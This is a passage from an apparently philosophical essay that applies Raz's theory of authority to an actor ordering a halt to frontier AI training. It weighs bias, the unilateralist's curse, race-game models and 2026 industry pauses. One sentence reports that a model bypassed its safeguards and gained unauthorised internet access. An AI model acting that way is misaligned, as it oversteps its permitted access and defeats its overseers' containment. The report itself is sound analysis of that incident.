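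Developers could also benefit from the actor's judgement by treating it as advice. Himma argues that if you can get the benefits of an expert's judgement by giving it great weight, it is more in your interest to do that than to give up your right to decide. He points to cancer patients who check their doctors' advice against the latest research. Suppose the actor only published warnings, and these led developers to miss 10% of dangerous runs instead of 20%, without needlessly stopping more runs. Orders would then prevent only five more disasters than the warnings did, and the break-even figure would be 36.

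Himma accepts that deferring to an expert can be rational when the expert is so much better that second-guessing them would probably lead to harm. He treats how often this happens as an empirical question. His argument also relies on the idea that nobody cares more about your interests than you do. That is a good reason for patients to keep control of their own treatment, but a much weaker one for AI developers to keep control of dangerous training runs, because most of the people they might harm are outsiders.

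### Bias in developers and in the actor

Developers have a motive to underestimate the danger. In *Reasons*, Raz gives the example of Jamie, who believes something because a hypnotist made him. The hypnosis explains Jamie's belief but gives him no reason to think it is true. Similarly, a company's managers might believe their next system is safe because the company will fail if they can't release it. They could still be right, but their confidence is weaker evidence of safety than it would be if they had nothing to lose.

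Competition can also push developers to continue even when they see the danger clearly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would harm a developer equally whether it led or followed, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its choice between the two. But if the developer thinks it is safer than its rival, fear of catastrophe makes it race harder, because it would rather build AGI itself than let the rival do so. In the model, this holds even if the developer's own safety research is inadequate.

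The same way of thinking can distort a developer's judgement. If it believes its rivals are reckless, it has an excuse to continue development and a motive to keep believing this. Every laboratory in a race might believe it is the safest, but at most one would be right.

An actor that halts AI development can have interests that would tend to make it overestimate the danger of other people's work. A laboratory that stopped its rivals would keep its lead for five years, and it could set the size limit just above its own next system. A coalition of states might want to stop other countries from developing military AI.

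Bias in either the developers or the actor changes the comparison of mistakes. Suppose commercial pressure makes the developers in the original example miss 30% of dangerous runs and wrongly stop only 5% of safe ones. If the actor's figures stay the same, the break-even figure falls from 12 to 9. Suppose instead that the developers keep their original figures, but the actor's wish to have no rivals makes it stop 50% of safe runs and miss only 2% of dangerous ones. The break-even figure then rises from 12 to 20.

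These averages could hide favouritism. An actor might stop half its rivals' safe runs while allowing dangerous runs of its own, so strictness toward rivals is not good evidence of caution. It would be more reassuring if the actor applied the limit to itself and let people who gained nothing from the halt set that limit.

Skill at building safe AI is weak evidence of fairness towards competitors. Defenders of pivotal acts sometimes reply that any group able to build safe AGI would have to be unusually competent and sane, and would probably want to leave humanity's future open. This might be true of some groups, but a group could sincerely want no say over the distant future and still be too quick to conclude that its rivals must stop now.

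The normal justification condition is comparative, though, so a somewhat biased actor could still meet it by judging AI danger better than a company whose survival depends on its next release.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if no actor is biased, a mistaken halt becomes more likely as more actors have the power to order one. Suppose five actors can each halt AI development, a halt would be a mistake, and each actor independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that it is justified. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one orders a halt is about 41%. With ten actors, it would be about 65%.

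*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. In its model, each agent wants only the common good and estimates an initiative's value with a random error. The agent with the highest estimate decides whether the initiative goes ahead, and that estimate is usually too high. The paper compares this to an auction in which the winner pays too much because the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the item's value. One of its historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have released rabbits there, and only one of them had to think it was harmless.

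When any of several actors can order a halt, the one that does is likely to favor halting more than the others. Suppose halts are justified half the time, and each actor independently judges correctly 90% of the time, whether or not a halt is justified. If only one actor can order a halt, its orders will be justified 90% of the time. If any of five actors can order one alone, a halt will be justified only 71% of the time. If one actor orders a halt after the other four have decided against it, the odds are more than 700 to one that the halt is a mistake.

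These numbers depend on the assumptions that the actors' errors are independent and that those who do nothing have decided a halt would be wrong. Actors who read the same research would tend to make the same mistakes, which would weaken the curse. Some might do nothing because they feared retaliation or hoped someone else would act, and their inaction would be weak evidence about whether a halt was justified.

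The curse also affects the comparison of mistakes, because a mistaken order from any actor affects developers. Suppose five possible actors have the original error rates, and any of them can stop a run. Together they will miss almost no dangerous runs but will wrongly stop 83% of the safe ones, which raises the break-even figure from 12 to 33.

Developers are subject to the unilateralist's curse too. If ten developers could each build the same dangerous system, and each independently has a 20% chance of missing the danger, there is an 89% chance that at least one will go ahead. This is a strong argument for some restraint on developers, even if they all care only about the common good. Bostrom and colleagues add that the same problem arises when any one member can spoil an effort that needs everyone's cooperation, as a single developer could spoil a voluntary halt.

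"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" recommends that when several people could each take an initiative alone, they become less willing to do so, by enough to remove the excess of mistaken initiatives. They can do this by sharing evidence and arguments, or by each asking how good the initiative would be if their own estimate were the highest in the group, as a sensible bidder does at an auction. In one version of the paper's model with four agents, each should act only if the initiative seems better than doing nothing by at least the typical size of an error in their estimates.

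A third way is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide what to do, summarised as "comply in action, defy in thought". This closely resembles Raz's pre-emption. The actor wants developers to accept this arrangement, but the principle of conformity implies that the actor should first accept it with others who could order a halt.

The group could decide by following existing laws and institutions or by holding a majority vote. In the example with five actors, a majority would wrongly order a halt less than 1% of the time, compared with 41% if any one of them could act alone. Scientists have also agreed to halt their own work before, as when a large group of American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different sources. The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 led to broad agreement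 on safety guidelines.

It's less clear who should vote on an AI halt. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to carry out an initiative may be skewed, because people who thought it a bad idea may never have developed the means. A laboratory that had always opposed forcible halts would probably not have built tools for disabling its rivals' chips, so it would have no vote. They also consider giving a vote to everyone the initiative would affect, but they leave the question open. Those affected by a halt would include the developers ordered to stop and the patients waiting for treatments.

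The main objection discussed in "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" is that the world has benefited greatly from people who defied the majority. For instance, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them probably thought he shouldn't. The paper replies that successful mavericks may be more memorable than harmful ones, and that a vote that included outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. It also accepts that where people are already too reluctant to act, the curse may do some good by making action more likely.

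That last point could apply to AI. If governments would hesitate until it was too late, the world might be better off with a few actors who were too willing to order a halt, especially if a missed danger was hundreds of times as bad as a needless stop. But an actor that thinks it has seen a danger the others missed can usually show them its evidence before it acts. The actor loses little by doing so, unless the evidence is itself dangerous to share or the catastrophe is only days away.

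## Testing whether a halt order solves the race between developers

A halting actor could help developers by ending a race that none of them can end alone, even if it judged AI danger no better than they do. This is the fifth reason on Raz's list, and it may be the actor's strongest claim to authority because it requires no special insight into AI, only that developers follow the order and expect one another to follow it.

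Raz gives the example of someone who takes charge at the scene of an accident. Suppose six strangers stop to help, and one of them starts giving instructions. She may know no more first aid than the others. But if they all decide for themselves, three might phone for an ambulance while nobody stops the traffic, so each of them helps the injured more by doing what she says, as long as most of the others do too. If the others ignored her, a man she sent to the corner to wave the ambulance in might wait for one that nobody had called.

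In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz applies this idea to two problems from game theory. In a coordination problem, people do well only if their choices fit together, as when drivers choose a side of the road. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone cooperated. Raz thinks authorities can properly help people solve both problems. In a prisoner's dilemma, a directive may require something its subjects had no sufficient reason to do alone. It can still satisfy the dependence thesis, because they already had reason to want to escape their situation.

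### Two games

Suppose two developers must each choose whether to halt or race. The scores below show how well each outcome fits all of a developer's reasons, including its own profits and other people's interests.

| | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer halts** | 4 | 0 |
| **Developer races** | 3 | 1 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each developer does best by matching its rival, whether the rival halts or races. If the rival halts with probability p, a developer that halts scores 4p on average, and one that races scores 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Halting is therefore better when p is above one half.

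Without an order, a developer might think there is a 40% chance that its rival will halt. Halting would then score 1.6 on average and racing 1.8, so it races. Its rival reasons the same way, so both race and score 1, when both could have halted and scored 4. A halt order gives them a limit and a starting date that they both know about, and a reason to expect each other to comply. If the order raises each developer's confidence that the other will halt to 60%, halting scores 2.4 on average and racing 2.2, so both halt without anyone threatening them.

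The more developers there are, the harder it is to give each one enough confidence that the others will comply. Suppose one developer breaking the halt removes its benefit for the rest, and each developer's compliance is independent of the others'. With three developers, each has to be at least 71% likely to comply before halting is the better choice. With ten, the figure is 93%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries, some of which belonged to people who dismissed safety concerns. If all 72 could exceed the limit, each would have to be 99% likely to comply. Far fewer can afford training runs above the limit, which makes the actor's task easier.

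With enforcement, a developer needs less confidence that its rival will halt. If racing brings an expected penalty of half a point, halting becomes the better choice once the rival is 25% likely to halt. If the expected penalty is more than one point, halting is better even for a developer that is certain its rival will race.

Changing one score turns this into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose racing against a rival that halts scores 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the developer would dominate the market. Racing now scores 1 + 4p on average and halting still scores 4p, so racing is always one point better, however confident the developer is that its rival will halt. An order without enforcement doesn't change these scores, but an expected penalty of more than one point for racing makes halting the better choice for both. If the actor detects only half of all hidden runs, the penalty for those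 it detects must exceed two points.

The prisoner's dilemma causes a problem for Raz's account. A developer that is confident it could hide a forbidden run while its rival halts scores 4 if it follows the order and 5 if it cheats. It benefits greatly from the order, because its rival would otherwise be racing, but it would conform better to its own reasons by disobeying. The actor therefore doesn't meet the normal justification condition for this developer, since the condition requires that the developer do better by obeying the authority, not just that it be better off because the authority exists.

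Raz can reply that the scores must include every reason the developer has. A developer that races while its rival halts unfairly takes advantage of the rival's restraint and creates a danger to outsiders that would not otherwise exist. If these reasons take two points off racing alone, it scores 3, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Two companies could therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma when the scores count only profits, and in an assurance game when they count the reasons that matter to Raz.

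The same reply can make the order less necessary. If joining a race that is already under way endangers outsiders by more than one point, racing against a racer scores below 0, and a developer has most reason to halt whatever its rival does. The actor might still help the developer see this, but could no longer claim that the developer needed an order to make halting worthwhile. *Against racing to AGI* defends a version of this view based on self-interest. It presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then argues that racing is bad for the racer too, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race.

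### Models of an AI race

Economists and AI researchers have built models that show when developers would be in each of these games. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises the best known model, which comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, each team has a level of capability and chooses how much safety work to do, from 0 (none) to 1 (full safety). Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its level of safety. A team that cuts safety improves its chance of winning but encourages its rivals to cut safety too.

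If the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by the teams' enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins as long as there is no disaster. It is 1 if a rival's safe victory would be as bad for the team as a disaster. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.3, so there is a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity reduces this to 40%. If the top two teams are equally capable, the winner's safety level is 0 and disaster is certain.

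Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. A halting actor's inspectors should therefore be careful about publishing how far each developer has got. If the halt broke down, their reports could make the race that followed more dangerous.

This model has only one round, and a team can't stop when it sees its rivals stop. Later models divide the race into steps. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers that take safety precautions spend more and progress more slowly, while those that don't may suffer a setback. The setback harms only the developer that took the risk, so the model fits ordinary product failures better than a catastrophe that would harm everyone. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that others discover a developer's unsafe work and refuse to buy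 its products. Such discoveries would do part of the job of a halting actor's inspectors.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that share the risk of disaster and can respond to each other over time. When that risk is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop, as in the assurance game. But if firms can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the others to give up first. An actor that monitors data centres could supply the information they lack.

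In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), safety research advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster can happen only when one of two firms takes its technology further than that research can make safe. Whether the firms race depends on how quickly the danger grows:

- When the danger is low, racing is stable, and two firms that are level never settle into holding back permanently.
- When it is intermediate, racing and holding back are both stable.
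- When it is high, holding back is stable and racing is not.

A halt order would make the most lasting difference when the danger is intermediate, because it could move the firms from racing to holding back, and neither would then gain by racing again. If the danger were low, the actor would have to keep enforcing the order, and if it were high, the firms could hold back without one. Real developers also disagree about how high the danger is, so one might expect a halt to last while another expects it to collapse.

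Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the difference between one developer stopping and all of them stopping. In the paper's scenario, three laboratories progress from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule, chosen to maximize their combined payoff, limits how much computing power each laboratory puts into making its AI more capable, it takes 69 months and the risk is 6%.

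The racing laboratories go faster because each of them demands a larger benefit before it will accept a delay. Gan calculates how much one more month must reduce the cumulative risk to be worth accepting. For a racing laboratory, this is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly rate at which they discount later rewards, π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize, and κ is how much an earlier arrival improves a laboratory's odds of winning it. In Gan's example, N is 3, r is 0.25%, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5, so the result is about 8.3%. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of this. Most of the rest comes from each laboratory counting only a third of the risk it creates. Under a common rule the figure is 0.25%, because a delay that affects every laboratory equally doesn't change who is likely to win.

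The model also shows that one laboratory achieves little by holding back alone. If nobody holds back, each laboratory puts 50% of its computing power into making its AI more capable, and the risk is 75%.

| Share of computing power used for capability research | Risk if one laboratory keeps to this share | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 68% | 52% |

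In Gan's model, a voluntary promise to go slowly would not last, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up even if the others kept their promises. Their commercial payoffs therefore form a prisoner's dilemma, and an order would need enforcement. If the common rule may delay the technology by at most 12 months, the risk is still 47%, so a short halt might do much less for developers than a long one.

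These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. Gan took the 75% from a forecasting group's worked example and set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would race as fast as he had assumed. The common rule still helps when he starts from a risk of 25%, reducing it to about 4%. The model also leaves out customers' benefits from faster progress and harm to everyone except the laboratories. The common rule limits research in general, whereas the halt order limits only the size of training runs, so developers might partly evade the order's purpose by making better use of smaller runs.

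Developers in real races are rarely level. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a two-player model in which the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants responded to their opponents' earlier choices, and that those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. The game was simplified, but something similar has happened in business. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. A leading developer might therefore need only assurance that others will stop, while a laggard might need the threat of a penalty.

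### What developers did in 2026

Events in 2026 give some evidence about which game real developers are playing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that requires more safeguards as its systems become more capable. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that in February, version 3.0 of the policy dropped a promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

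This fits the result in *Racing to the Precipice* that a larger lead lets the winner take more safety precautions. It also suggests that Anthropic's willingness to stop depends on its rivals. But it doesn't show which game the company is in, because in both games a developer with close rivals that keep racing does better by racing too. The games differ in what a developer would do if its rivals stopped.

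More than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they warned that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to coordinate a slowdown do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create those tools. Not all of the signatories wanted a slowdown. One, a Google employee, thought that deliberately controlling the pace might do more harm than good, but preferred planning ahead to panicking in a crisis.

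Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democracies then negotiate with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours. But Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators, not to slowing down alone. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, supported Amodei but added that research itself was unlikely to slow.

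One would expect these endorsements from developers in an assurance game, but they are weak evidence, because a developer that secretly intends to race would also call for a joint slowdown. It benefits if its rival halts, scoring 3 instead of 1 in the assurance game above and 5 instead of 1 in the prisoner's dilemma.

Companies' actions are better evidence than their statements, and some companies did stop work on their own. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to release, while it improved its security and monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI delayed training again in September,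 after a model bypassed its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. In November, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model until at least January, and Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

So developers sometimes have enough reason to stop even if their rivals continue, at least for a few weeks. This counts against the claim that stopping first is always too risky for a developer. But these pauses were much smaller than the halt order would require. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that Anthropic's delay would last at least six weeks and that its smaller-scale research continued. A company can usually recover from falling six weeks behind, but it would probably never catch up if it stopped alone for five years. Both companies also acknowledged that slowing down puts them at some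 disadvantage against their competitors.

Amodei seems to doubt that assurance would be enough for everyone. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes his argument that regulation works best because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". In a second essay in November, he wrote that only a law could ensure widespread compliance, according to UA.News. If he is right that some developers would carry on even if the others stopped, halting them would take enforcement as well as an order.

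None of the agreements that companies had reached by then would end the race. On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. As Gan describes it, the accord asks each company to have internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development. If the audits led all three laboratories in Gan's model to raise the share of computing power they use for safety from 5% to 25%, they would race even faster, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. With the same safety work under a common rule, the risk would be about 4%.

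The law may prevent developers from making a stronger agreement among themselves. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, an agreement between competitors to slow down could count as a restriction of output or innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Two American companies might each prefer to stop if the other did, yet be unable to promise this to each other without legal risk. A government could solve this problem by granting an exemption or ordering the halt itself, but a private laboratory could not, so the legal barrier supports the authority of only some possible halting actors.

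Antitrust law exists to prevent cartels, and The American Conservative argues that slowing AI development would create one that protects companies like Anthropic from newer competitors. Gan's common rule maximises the laboratories' combined payoff, which is also what a cartel would aim for. If developers welcomed a halt order, that would therefore be poor evidence that they had most reason to follow it, since Raz's test also counts the interests of customers, patients and everyone else the order would affect.

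As of autumn 2026, developers had asked for help coordinating a slowdown, but the two governments best placed to order and enforce one, those of the United States and China, had not agreed to it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reported that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's president, Xi Jinping, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook".

### Whether coordination requires authority

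If developers are in an assurance game, a halt order could get them all to stop without having authority. In *The Authority of the State* (1988), the legal philosopher Leslie Green argues that conventions can solve coordination problems without authority. Once people expect each other to keep to one side of the road, each has reason to do the same, and nobody needs a duty to obey whoever suggested it. Similarly, a halt order might just announce a limit and a date. Developers would then stop because they expected the others to stop, and a well-known scientist's proposal might have worked equally well.

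AI companies already copy some of each other's practices without being ordered to. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei saying that he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. Amodei says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. However, such a practice can help a company compete for staff, whereas a company that stops training large systems falls behind its competitors.

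Green's objection works well for the start of a halt, when everyone knows what the others are supposed to do, but less well over five years. Suppose a developer reconsiders every week whether its rivals are still complying, and each time has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding from a rumour that one of them has started a forbidden run. Over 260 weeks, its chance of never making this mistake is 0.99²⁶⁰, or about 7%. If it leaves the question to inspectors whose weekly chance of a false alarm is 0.1%, the chance of no false alarm is about 77%.

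This is a reason for the order to pre-empt each developer's own judgment. A developer that treats the order as binding leaves the actor to investigate its suspicions about rivals and doesn't act on them itself, so it avoids destroying a halt that it has most reason to keep. Its rivals are safer too, since they don't have to worry about how it will interpret the latest rumour. The actor can also correct the limit during the halt, and everyone can move to the new one at once. With only a convention, a developer that adopted a better limit before the others might look as if it was cheating.

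The argument depends on the inspectors knowing more than the developers do. The New Indian Express compares a limit on AI progress with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty did not cover underground tests, because other countries could not detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre training a more powerful system looks the same as one answering people's questions. An actor that cannot see inside data centres might have only rumours to go on, and developers would then have little reason to defer to it.

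Another objection is that this ground for authority depends entirely on power. If everyone expects developers to obey the actor because it can destroy their chips, it can coordinate them, while a wiser and fairer body that nobody fears cannot. Power would then seem to create a right to rule. Raz has to accept part of this. When authority rests on coordination, a de facto authority has an advantage over a better-informed body that nobody follows, because that body can't help people to act together. The woman at the accident, for example, may have authority only because she has the loudest voice.

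An actor may be able to get developers to obey an order that they have no reason to want. If the order stops research that was safe and would have saved many lives, developers might each score half a point by obeying, compared with 1 for racing, so the actor would have coordinated them on a worse outcome. Power also matters less here than the expectations it creates. If a coalition of states and a laboratory were equally powerful and set different limits, neither could coordinate developers until each developer knew which limit the others were following. An actor with little power could succeed if developers trusted one another to follow its limit.

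### What to compare the order with

Racing is so bad that almost any actor that ends it will seem to meet the normal justification condition if the baseline is a world without any authority over AI development. Far fewer will if the baseline is the best available alternative, such as an order from a treaty body.

Suppose that over the next ten years the chance of catastrophe would be 20% if developers raced, 10% if they followed a laboratory's halt order, and 6% if they followed a treaty. Following the order is much safer than racing but less safe than following the treaty. However, an alternative is available only if people could really bring it about. If the treaty has a 50% chance of coming into force in time, and the race continues otherwise, relying on it carries a 13% risk of catastrophe, so the laboratory's order is better. Relying on the treaty is better only if its chance of coming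 into force in time is above about 71%.

An alternative to the halt order could work without any authority. Gan considers an ideal case in which every laboratory immediately publishes whatever it learns about making AI more capable. No laboratory can get ahead, and each one's discoveries speed up the others equally, so they all slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. Gan notes that real laboratories publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who would also learn from what they publish. Publication could also help people who want to misuse AI. A halting actor would still have to explain why its order was better than the kind of open publication developers could actually achieve.

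Raz's 2006 wording suggests a narrower baseline than either of these, namely how well the same developer would do if it did not intend to be guided by the order. Suppose the laboratory has already issued its order and most developers are complying. A developer that disobeys doesn't create a treaty and probably restarts the race. If following the order is better than restarting the race, the order can bind the developer even though a treaty would have been better for everyone.

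This would be too generous to an actor that had removed the alternatives itself. If the woman at the accident had sent a paramedic away, she couldn't claim authority over the other bystanders by pointing out that nobody else was in charge. Likewise, a laboratory that wrecked treaty negotiations by threatening to destroy other countries' chips shouldn't gain a right to command from their failure. A developer might still do better by following the laboratory than by restarting the race, so Raz's theory may imply that the order binds. It is more plausible that the developer has good reason to comply for everyone's safety, but that the laboratory has no right to demand this. That would be one of the cases in which meeting Raz's two conditions is not enough.

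Whether the actor should take power in the first place is a separate question, and answering it requires a comparison with the best available alternative. An actor that could help negotiate a treaty, and has time to, can't justify ordering a halt on its own just by showing that its order would be better than a race.

The laboratory's authority over developers can also change during the five years. Suppose a treaty body issues a better limit in the third year, and most developers start to follow it. A developer that kept to the laboratory's limit would then no longer be coordinating with most of the others, so the laboratory would lose the authority it had gained from coordinating them.

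## Deciding which developers and which matters the authority covers

On Raz's view, authority is piecemeal, so an actor that halts AI development has to meet the normal justification condition for each developer it claims to bind and on each matter its order covers. Showing that it would improve a typical developer's conduct doesn't establish its authority over every developer.

### Experts and laypeople

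Raz's expert pharmacologist may be free of the government's authority over the safety of drugs, but her exemption covers nothing else, so she still has to obey the speed limit. *The Morality of Freedom* also describes someone who has spent his whole life in a small village by a river and may not be subject to the government's authority over navigation and conservation there. His exemption depends on his knowledge of that river rather than on qualifications, so it would not extend to another river.

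*Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* uses invented patients to show that expertise doesn't always exempt people from authority. Andy knows nothing about medicine, so he does better by taking what Eboo, a doctor, tells him to take. Dave is also a doctor, and his mother, who likes to give out folk remedies, has no authority over his treatment. But Eboo might have authority over Dave even if Dave knows slightly more about the illness, because Dave's feelings about his own health could distort his judgement.

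A leading AI laboratory is in Dave's position. It knows more about its models than any inspector but also has the most to gain from releasing them. If it would judge its own models correctly 90% of the time with no money at stake, but only 75% of the time under commercial pressure, an inspector who is right 80% of the time could have authority over it.

Raz thinks that states usually have less authority than they claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) reports his view that a state claims its laws pre-empt all of its citizens' reasons for action, except where the laws provide otherwise. No government is likely to improve every citizen's conduct on every matter. Raz therefore denies a general obligation to obey the law, and he holds governments to the same conditions as any other practical authority, as the chapter *Raz's "Service Conception" of Authority* explains.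 A coalition of states would therefore have to meet those conditions too, even though its members are governments.

Some critics, including Himma, complain that the service conception justifies too much authority because it sets no substantive limits. *The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012) replies that Raz does describe such limits, though "reluctantly and equivocally". Authority is already partly limited by being piecemeal. An actor with authority over large training runs would not also gain authority over a company's prices or its choice of staff.

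### The smallest-domain rule

In his 2006 article, Raz says that an actor has authority over a domain, meaning a range of matters, only if it meets the conditions for the domain as a whole and is not known to fail them in any part of it. If it is known to fail them in one part, its authority covers only the rest. So a halting actor that is known to do worse than developers on one or two matters lacks authority over those matters, even if it does better overall.

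Suppose a developer faces 100 decisions, 80 about whether training runs are safe and 20 about which safety research to pursue. Deciding alone, it gets 70% of each kind right, while the actor gets 90% right about runs but only 50% about research. The developer makes the most good decisions, 86, if it follows the actor on runs and decides about research itself. Following the actor on everything gives 82, which is better than the 70 it makes alone but doesn't justify authority over the whole domain.

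The actor will still be wrong about eight of the 80 runs, and the developer would do better to ignore it on those eight. They remain within the actor's authority because nobody can identify them in advance. If exceptions didn't have to be identifiable in advance, every mistaken directive could count as a separate domain outside the actor's authority, and an authority would bind people only when it was right.

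A developer that claims an exemption therefore has to describe the exempt part in terms it can apply without first deciding whether the directive is correct. "Research on how our own models work" meets this requirement, but "runs that the actor has wrongly called dangerous" does not. "Runs that repeat a design we have already tested" also meets it, but the developer would also need a record showing that it judges those runs better than the actor does. A record from before the dispute is stronger evidence than one compiled during it.

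An actor could exploit the rule by hiding its mistakes, since it keeps authority over any part of the domain where nobody knows that it fails. To prevent this, the rule has to count failures that a developer could discover with reasonable effort.

### Dividing the halt order

The halt order concerns only the size of training runs. An actor that wanted it to last five years would probably have to add other rules. Otherwise developers could get round the limit by stealing a more capable model, by having existing models speed up their research, or by using published methods that make smaller runs more powerful. Suppose the expanded order has five parts:

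- **Training size:** no developer may carry out a training run above the limit.
- **Security:** developers must protect their models and chips from theft in the ways the actor specifies.
- **Internal use:** no developer may have its models carry out AI research without close human supervision.
- **Publication:** developers need the actor's approval to publish new training methods or a model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run the model.
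- **Safety research:** the actor decides which safety projects each developer works on.

Suppose also that the actor is a coalition of states. Its inspectors visit large data centres, and its intelligence agencies track attempts to steal models. The coalition gives the order to four hypothetical subjects. A leading laboratory builds the most capable models and has a strong safety team. An open-weight developer with 20 employees publishes its models' weights for anyone to download and alter, and could rent enough chips for one run above the limit. A state project, run by a military with its own counter-intelligence service, lets inspectors measure how much computation it uses but not examine its models. A university group studies other people's models and could never afford a run near the limit.

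In the table, "knows better" means the actor judges the matter better than the subject does. "Coordination only" means the actor has no such advantage, but the subject still does better by following a rule that its rivals also follow. "Neither" means the actor fails the normal justification condition. The table does not cover whether a subject has reason to decide the matter for itself.

| | Leading laboratory | Small open-weight developer | State project | University group |
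|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training size** | Coordination only | Knows better | Coordination only | Neither |
| **Security** | Knows better | Knows better, for unreleased models | Neither | Knows better |
| **Internal use** | Coordination only | Knows better | Coordination only | Neither |
| **Publication** | Knows better | Knows better | Neither | Knows better |
| **Safety research** | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |

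The inspectors know better than the small developer where to limit training size, because they have seen many large runs and the developer has little experience of them. The leading laboratory and the state project know their own models better than the inspectors do, so the actor has to rely on coordination to justify its authority over them. The limit makes no difference to the university group, which would stay below it without being told to. If a donor gave the group enough computing power for a very large run, its entry would change to "knows better".

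Coordination adds little to the actor's case for authority over security, because a developer has reason to guard a dangerous model whether or not its rivals guard theirs. The case rests instead on what the actor's intelligence agencies know about thieves. The leading laboratory may lack this knowledge, since even excellent engineers may never have seen how a foreign spy service works, but the military's own intelligence service knows at least as much as the actor. Under the smallest-domain rule, the actor's authority over the small developer's security covers only models that the developer hasn't released, because guarding a model that anyone can download achieves nothing.

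Automated research could let the leading laboratory or the state project pull ahead of the other without a forbidden training run, so each has reason to hold back if the other does. The small developer has never let models work unsupervised for long, and the inspectors have seen what happened when other companies did. The university group uses models for short experiments, which it understands as well as any inspector does.

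A training method may look harmless to the university group but become dangerous when combined with unpublished results at two other companies. The actor's inspectors have seen those results and the group hasn't, so they can judge better whether the method should be published, even if they aren't better scientists. The state project publishes nothing, so the publication rule doesn't help it.

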